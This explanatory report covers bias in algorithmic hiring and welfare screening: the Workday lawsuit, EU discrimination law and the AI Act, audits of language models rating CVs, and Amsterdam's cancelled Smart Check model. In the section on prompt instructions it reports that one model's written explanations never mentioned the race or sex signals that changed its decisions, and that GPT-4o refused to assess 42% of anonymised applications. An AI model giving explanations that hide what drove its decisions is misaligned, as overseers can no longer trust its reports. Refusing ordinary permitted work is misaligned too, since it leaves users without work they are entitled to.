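Plaintiffs have had difficulty getting evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a June 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. A company that tests its models through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep bad results from the people those models rejected. It would have less protection if it relied on the tests in its defence.

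On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected applicants, and to break up the group bringing the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says nobody can judge the three disputed features together, because employers switch them on and configure them separately. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causes.

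Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end that way. The useful comparison is how often older applicants succeeded relative to younger ones, with and without the feature, but the missing ages make that impossible for now. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

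### How EU law justifies a gap

EU law also distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, and the law allows it only in narrow cases. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

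Suppose a hiring model gives points for unbroken employment, which disadvantages women who took time off to raise children. The employer might say that it wants people with up-to-date skills, which is a legitimate aim. Once an applicant has presented facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that the points help to achieve that aim and that a less harmful method, such as a skills test, would not achieve it. In the United States, the applicant would have to prove that the skills test was a workable alternative.

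Group-specific thresholds are risky in Europe too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. The court allows employers to prefer the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, as long as they still consider each candidate individually. An automatic lower threshold for one group would be unlikely to meet that condition.

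### The AI Act and sensitive data

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include most software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. The data used to train and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. A 2026 package of amendments, the digital omnibus, postponed these duties for systems in those areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

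To look for bias against an ethnic group, a developer needs to know who belongs to it. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Guessing ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice also treats data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait as sensitive. People can consent to the processing, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so bias by sex or age is easier to measure.

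The AI Act therefore contains an exception. It originally let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The omnibus extended the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, but the processing must still be strictly necessary.

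The extension matters because a model can pass the developer's tests but fail on an employer's own applicants, as at pymetrics. However, more organisations may now hold lists of people's ethnicity or religion, which others could steal or misuse. The duty to delete the data reduces that risk but makes repeated audits harder, because the organisation has to collect the data again if the population later changes.

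### Does the Act regulate discrimination or only bias?

In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is really a product-safety law. It deals with bias, meaning statistical imbalances that engineers can measure and reduce. Whether a result is discrimination still depends on older law. So a measurable gap may be lawful if the employer can justify it, and an employer may break the law by using a protected attribute to reject someone even when the model's selection rates are equal.

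Deman also sees a gap in how the Act handles bias that emerges during use, and Liu's account supports this concern. Developers must monitor a system's performance, but the Act does not specify what should trigger a review. They must repeat the formal assessment only after a substantial change to the system. Fairness drift could therefore go unchecked for a long time.

The separation is less complete in practice than in theory. The Act requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination forbidden by EU law, so they cannot choose their tests without considering that law. A claimant who obtains the developer's records could also use them to show that discrimination is likely, and the employer would then have to justify its model. But a developer that meets every technical duty in the Act could still supply a model that an employer cannot lawfully use.

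## Do these remedies work for large language models?

A large language model learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. An employer can give such a model a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model can answer without any training on that employer's past decisions. This is convenient, but the lack of such training removes much of what the remedies described so far rely on.

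Often no outcome is recorded, so nobody can calculate error rates, precision or calibration. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an evaluation of hiring models, had to measure bias on one set of CVs and predictive accuracy on another, because the first set didn't record who suited the job.

There may be no obvious threshold for selecting applicants either. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. When only a 5 was enough for selection, Black applicants had a higher selection rate than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants had the higher rate, and when a 3 was enough, the rates were almost equal.

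The same model may also screen tenants, answer legal questions and write references, so a correction that works for one task may fail for another. Most employers rent the model from a provider, which controls its training and usually keeps its internal workings private.

### Testing models with matched applications

A correspondence test compares a model's ratings of applications that differ only in signals of traits such as race and sex, so it needs no recorded outcomes. Gaebler and colleagues changed names, pronouns and similar signals to make eight versions of each teaching application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left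 out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models for a simple yes or no on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually gave both members of a pair the same answer. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split:

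χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The test detects only the effects of the signals the auditor changes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, so those gaps came mostly from differences in qualifications or other clues to race and sex. *PopResume* (2026) adds that inserting a name into someone else's CV breaks the usual links between group membership and schooling or career, so the test cannot show how a gap among real applicants arises.

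### Why studies disagree about the direction of bias

In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male applicants. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. The researchers think developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality.

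A model's age cannot be the whole explanation. One model is weak evidence about others from the same year, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants for teaching jobs. They may have used a different version of GPT-3.5, but the task also differed.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after the later training. Across 20 fully trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less likely than others. The later training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty. Part of this happened because the models barely responded to anything in a profile, including qualifications,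 before that training. The weight they gave to qualifications also rose three- to fivefold.

The direction of bias also depends on how a CV signals gender or ethnicity and on what the model is asked. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models reading anonymised CVs from Singapore favoured details that suggested Chinese or white men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them. An employer therefore cannot infer the direction of bias in its own system from a published test of another system.

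### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest constraint to apply is to tell the model to ignore race and sex. Earlier studies found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it often failed when the task was more like real hiring. They tested four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles, on CVs from IT workers.

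In a simple test, gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps always favoured Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

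Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the models had to be selective. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the signal of race or sex changed, but none of its written explanations mentioned either. An auditor who reads a model's reasons instead of comparing its decisions could therefore miss the bias.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 CVs in Japanese. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than otherwise identical candidates with male names. Telling the models to disregard names and sex made no meaningful difference overall. GPT-4o's gap fell from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations, while Llama 3.3's rose from 0.07 to 0.13.

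Software that deleted the names removed nearly all the gap, but GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the applications. Deleting names also leaves other clues to race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured otherwise anonymous applicants who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Instead of asking a model to ignore race and sex, a developer can try to remove them from its calculations. As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks edited these in four steps:

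1. They ran the model on invented cases that differed in race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u that separates the groups.
3. The point halfway between the groups' average positions along u gave a neutral value b.
4. Whenever the model read a CV, they replaced each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

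Suppose the average position along u is 3 for text about white people and 1 for text about Black people, so the neutral value is 2. The edit moves a CV at 2.8 and a CV at 1.3 both to 2, and leaves the activations unchanged in every direction perpendicular to u.

This reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It also worked on the college clues, even though the researchers had found the directions using other signals. The table shows its side effects on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the share of applicants the model accepted in the realistic setting.

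| Model | Exam score, before and after | Applicants accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the last row. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower rate to the higher one increases the overall rate by 6 points. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model more lenient. An employer would need to check whether the model still picked suitable people.

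The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer can apply it to an open model it runs itself, but only the provider can apply it to a closed model such as Claude or GPT. The experiments also covered only Black and white men and women applying for jobs in one line of work.

A model can make equal decisions while still encoding information about race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found such a signal in several open models. Artificially strengthening it reversed some decisions in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, though not reliably in Llama-3.1. Removing this kind of information more thoroughly can reduce accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a new removal method on Llama-2-7B's activations. A classifier's accuracy in recovering a person's sex from them fell from 78.1% to 63.3%, but accuracy in recovering the person's profession also fell,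 by 6.7 points.

### Fine-tuning and training text

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, and the training method can matter as much as the examples. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could learn to balance different kinds of personal traits in their writing. With the same data, models trained to imitate example answers balanced the traits 99.87% of the time, while models trained on pairs of answers, with the better one marked, did so 4.51% of the time. The task was writing, so the result may not carry over to decisions about applicants.

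Wang, Shen and Thaler found that further training can change hiring decisions greatly, including in unintended ways. They suspect that the choice of training examples explains why disabled candidates did worst. In the safety training data for Olmo 3, the only model family they tested whose data is fully open, there were 34% fewer examples supporting equality for disabled people than for gender equality, and 40% fewer than for racial equality. This is a correlation in one model family, and they did not test whether adding examples would remove the penalty.

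A developer can also balance the text used in the first stage of training. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) took every sentence with a gendered word and added a copy with the gender reversed, so "she is a nurse" would be followed by "he is a nurse". This enlarged the text by about 59% and clearly reduced bias, and with enough training the models performed almost as well as before. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from balancing the genders. But the models were very small, and the experiment did not involve hiring.

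Filters that remove harmful text from training data can also make vulnerable groups more under-represented. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found both effects in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, which reviewed 55 technical reports and tested the filters developers use. One reason is that crude filters treat a group's ordinary language as offensive. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes how the banned-word list used to filter C4, a widely used collection of web text, disproportionately removes African American Language.

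### When groups should be treated differently

All these tests assume that the right answer ignores group membership, but the law sometimes requires treating groups differently. A US shop that bans headwear at work may refuse a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assumed models should ignore such differences.

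They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is

correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was justified).

A model that makes 600 correct distinctions in the first half and 200 unjustified ones in the second scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 (600 ÷ 800) on contextual awareness.

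GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular tests of equal treatment, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but denied it when told to be fair.

Some low scores may reflect a disagreement about values. Four of the sets contain questions about what people should do, including whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans to certain jobs, and many people would reject the answers marked as correct. The legal questions are based on US law at the end of 2024.

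Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can make these distinctions but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They first asked the model whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then asked for its answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets about values, and this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set. But a model can raise that score just by distinguishing more often, and Wang, Phan and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging distinctions also produced more unjustified ones.

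An instruction to ignore religion may suit CV screening but lead to bad advice about a request for religious accommodation, so an employer that uses one model for several tasks should test it separately on each.

### How long does an audit stay valid?

A correspondence test measures a model as it was on the day of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one test over 13 months to see how long the results held. Models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Anthropic read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name varied to signal sex and one of six origins. The founder's university also varied, between elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and less prestigious ones in the same three countries.

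Each run used 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six on each of six different pitches in October 2026, for a total of 46 runs and 248,400 calls.

On the original pitch, founders from elite universities received more money than other founders in all 16 runs, and so did women compared with men. With the six pitches, the elite-university premium was significant in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Attending an elite university is not a protected attribute, and a premium for it may be justified. Facchini chose this premium because it was large enough to track over time.

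By the second round, only one of the first four models was still available in the same way.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Minimum notice in the provider's policy | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still served, with shutdown set for January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired in May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down in June 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
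| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the service Facchini used | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |

GPT-4.1's elite premium fell by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. The nine effects Facchini measured changed significantly as a group, but no single change was significant under the stricter test, which accounted for the small number of names and the multiple comparisons.

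It is hard to know how much of this change was lasting. Facchini repeated each run only once, and the premium in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a larger shift than GPT-4.1's over a year. The 2025 responses also have no record of which model version produced them.

The replacement models still favoured elite founders, sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement. However, Facchini tested the old and new models a year apart for every provider except OpenAI, so other changes during that year could have contributed to the differences.

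Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, probably because they learn from similar data, but that an audit provides evidence about only one model on one date. Facchini developed this theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and it covers a single task. One proposed solution is to audit the class by testing successive models from a provider, which could establish that elite founders have an advantage. This would work less well for race, because Gao and colleagues found that even the direction of the gap differed between models.

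Evidence about a model can become outdated if the provider replaces the model or changes its safety filters, its default settings or the computers it runs on. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in a model's answers alerts customers to such a change. An audit counts for a year under New York's law, but the notice periods are all shorter than that. None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that the model will stay the same.

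Facchini therefore proposes auditing again whenever a provider announces that it will retire a model or redirects requests to another one, and recording in every response which model version produced it. Organisations should also keep the exact prompts and scoring rules so that they can repeat the test. Repeating it is practical, since one run of 5,400 calls to Claude took about an hour.

OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's answers, but it does not publish the dates. An organisation that rents a model therefore needs regular spot checks as well as audits after announced changes. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers decides when the model changes, and can also edit the model's internal representation.

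## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a conventional prediction model for screening welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias, reweighted its training data and consulted the people the model would affect, then cancelled the project after a trial on real applicants. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the project because the city let journalists examine the model and its results.

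Dutch officials had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### A model designed to be fair

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To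 Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a person's score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None recorded sex, nationality or age, and the developers also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee would then check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register.

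The training data, drawn from 3,400 past investigations, had two weaknesses. The cases were labelled by whether staff had judged them "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Also, more than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in practice.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their representatives, did not. In March 2022 it called for the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to year of birth as a risk factor. The developers removed age and some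 other features, but changing the model could not resolve the council's main objection, which was to the project itself.

### Which group did the first model treat worse?

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published these figures for the original model. A "positive" is a flag, which is unfavourable to the applicant.

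| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The last row is one minus precision. On that measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The other three measures show the opposite bias, with gaps ranging from 4 points to more than 18.

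Much of this is explained by the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that needed investigating. Dividing the third row by the second gives the share that did not, which was 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. The recorded base rates were therefore about 47% and 60%. No realistic model could have equalised every row with base rates that far apart.

The city chose the third measure because it saw an unjustified investigation as a burden that each group should bear equally. It rejected the fourth because it thought that measure was about the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. The third measure is also easier to calculate, because a city has to investigate only the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it didn't flag had nothing wrong with their applications.

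But the chosen measure understates the risk to innocent people in a group with a high base rate, because such a group has fewer innocent people to flag. Suppose the city had met its own standard by cutting the non-Dutch figure in the third row to 13.70%. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 13.70 ÷ 40.3, or 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. If caseworkers had also been too ready to label non-Dutch applications as suspicious, some of the 60% base rate was label bias, and all the error measures would understate the problem.

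### Reweighting the past investigations

The original model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers. The city corrected only for nationality, using the kind of reweighting described earlier. Among cases that merited investigation, the city gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases.

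In tests before the pilot, the correction made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city's internal tests showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children, so its own bias analysis could not have revealed the disparity for parents.

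According to *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting suits cases where the goal is equal rates of positive predictions and the model makes too many for one group and too few for another. It does the most harm to small groups with high base rates, and neither overall accuracy nor parity measures reveal that harm. Amsterdam wanted to equalize the share of wrong flags rather than the share of all flags, so reweighting was an indirect method. The city did check the share of wrong flags, but only for the groups it had thought of.

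### Must closing one gap widen another?

Lighthouse Reports called the growth of the other gap "mathematically guaranteed". It argued that when base rates differ, reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. This goes further than the impossibility theorems, which rule out exact equality on every measure at once but do not show that narrowing one gap always widens another.

The figures for the original model provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants at random:

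| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 35.1% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Three gaps shrink and the fourth stays the same. Even the gap in true positive rates falls, from about 15 percentage points to 3. This shows that the trade-off is not mathematically necessary, though the policy would be a poor choice because it treats people differently by nationality and drops a fifth of the correct flags along with the wrong ones.

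It often happens anyway because a correction usually removes the least certain flags on one group and adds uncertain flags on the other. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. Removing the doubtful ones makes the rest more reliable still, while the extra flags on Dutch applicants are more likely to be wrong.

No theorem implies that helping one group must harm another, although Lighthouse Reports described such harm as unavoidable. The developers could have added parents to the groups they were balancing and tested how that affected the rest of the model.

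### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and Lighthouse Reports found that they were hardly more likely to uncover a problem than those under the old system.

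According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This account is more favorable than the journalists' findings and hard to reconcile with them. The lack of a clean comparison may be part of the reason. Sources disagree even on the basic design of the trial. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications. The journalists' version is easier to check because they published their tables and code.

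### Why did the model get worse?

The rise in investigations is easier to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will give scores that are too high for a population in which few are. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applicants need investigating, the starting odds are 7 ÷ 93, or 0.075, instead of even. The same evidence then gives odds of 0.075 × 1.27 = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people who probably needed investigating, the city would have needed a threshold near 0.93.

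This calculation is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the share with real problems. But it supports the journalists' view that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been a simple fix.

A low threshold does not so easily explain why the bias changed direction. Nor does the reweighting by itself, since the reweighted model had looked balanced by nationality before the pilot. Something else must have changed, or the earlier balance or the later gap was partly luck. There are several candidates:

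- **Different applicants.** The earlier applications dated from the pandemic, and people applying in 2023 may have had different finances and housing. A correction tuned to the first population could then overshoot in the second.
- **Different judgements.** If the staff who checked flags in the pilot had a different idea of "investigation-worthy" from the earlier experts, the count of wrong flags would change even if the applicants did not.
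- **Chance.** Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The z-test gives 1.4, which is not significant. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1, which is barely significant.

Totals at a single threshold cannot distinguish between these explanations. With individual scores, an analyst could recalculate the gaps at every threshold and compare the two sets of applicants. To test the investigators' judgements, a second team would have to review the same files without seeing the first team's verdicts. Testing for chance would require a larger sample, because detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2% with 80% power takes about 3,200 people of each sex, four times the size of the whole pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough.

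### An audit without the applicants' records

The journalists needed tests on real applicant data to reach these findings. The city gave them the code, several versions of the model and its documentation, but European privacy law barred the city from sharing data on individual applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city sent back only totals.

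The totals were counts of true and false positives and negatives for eight ways of dividing applicants, by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the first trial and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could use them to calculate any of the measures in the first table above, including ones the city had not chosen, which is how they found the result for parents.

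The method depends on trusting the city, which could have sent false numbers. The journalists saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The journalists worried more about reproducibility, because the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also covered only one trait at a time, so they could not show results for combined groups such as migrant women. To make such audits routine, a city could archive the exact data behind each result and let a regulator watch the tests run.

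### What people learned from it

In October 2023, the city executive replied to a critical report from its audit office. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) rejected a ban on algorithms and argued that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms. It also promised to discuss with the city council how best to exclude bias and what trade-offs that involves. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed in April 2024. The city put the project's cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

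A pilot of 1,600 people could hardly have shown with certainty that the model was fair, even if it had been. The caseworkers would have failed the same standard, since the city's own tests found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that cancelling the model was itself a decision to go back to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

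Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, gave it a better reason to stop, which was that it had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. If the journalists' figures are right, his argument holds whatever caused the bias, because the model sent more people to investigators without finding problems more reliably. He had also warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness to people with several disadvantages at once.

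Members of the Participation Council said the old system was also discriminatory, but they did not see that as a reason to accept a new one. They wanted the city to deal with low benefits, heavy paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on all risk profiling by government algorithms, with agencies stopping the profiling before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

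A ban or a better screening model would not address how people are treated after an investigation. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis for months.

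De Zwart suggested that the city build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could also be biased and might overlook some groups, but a person it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.
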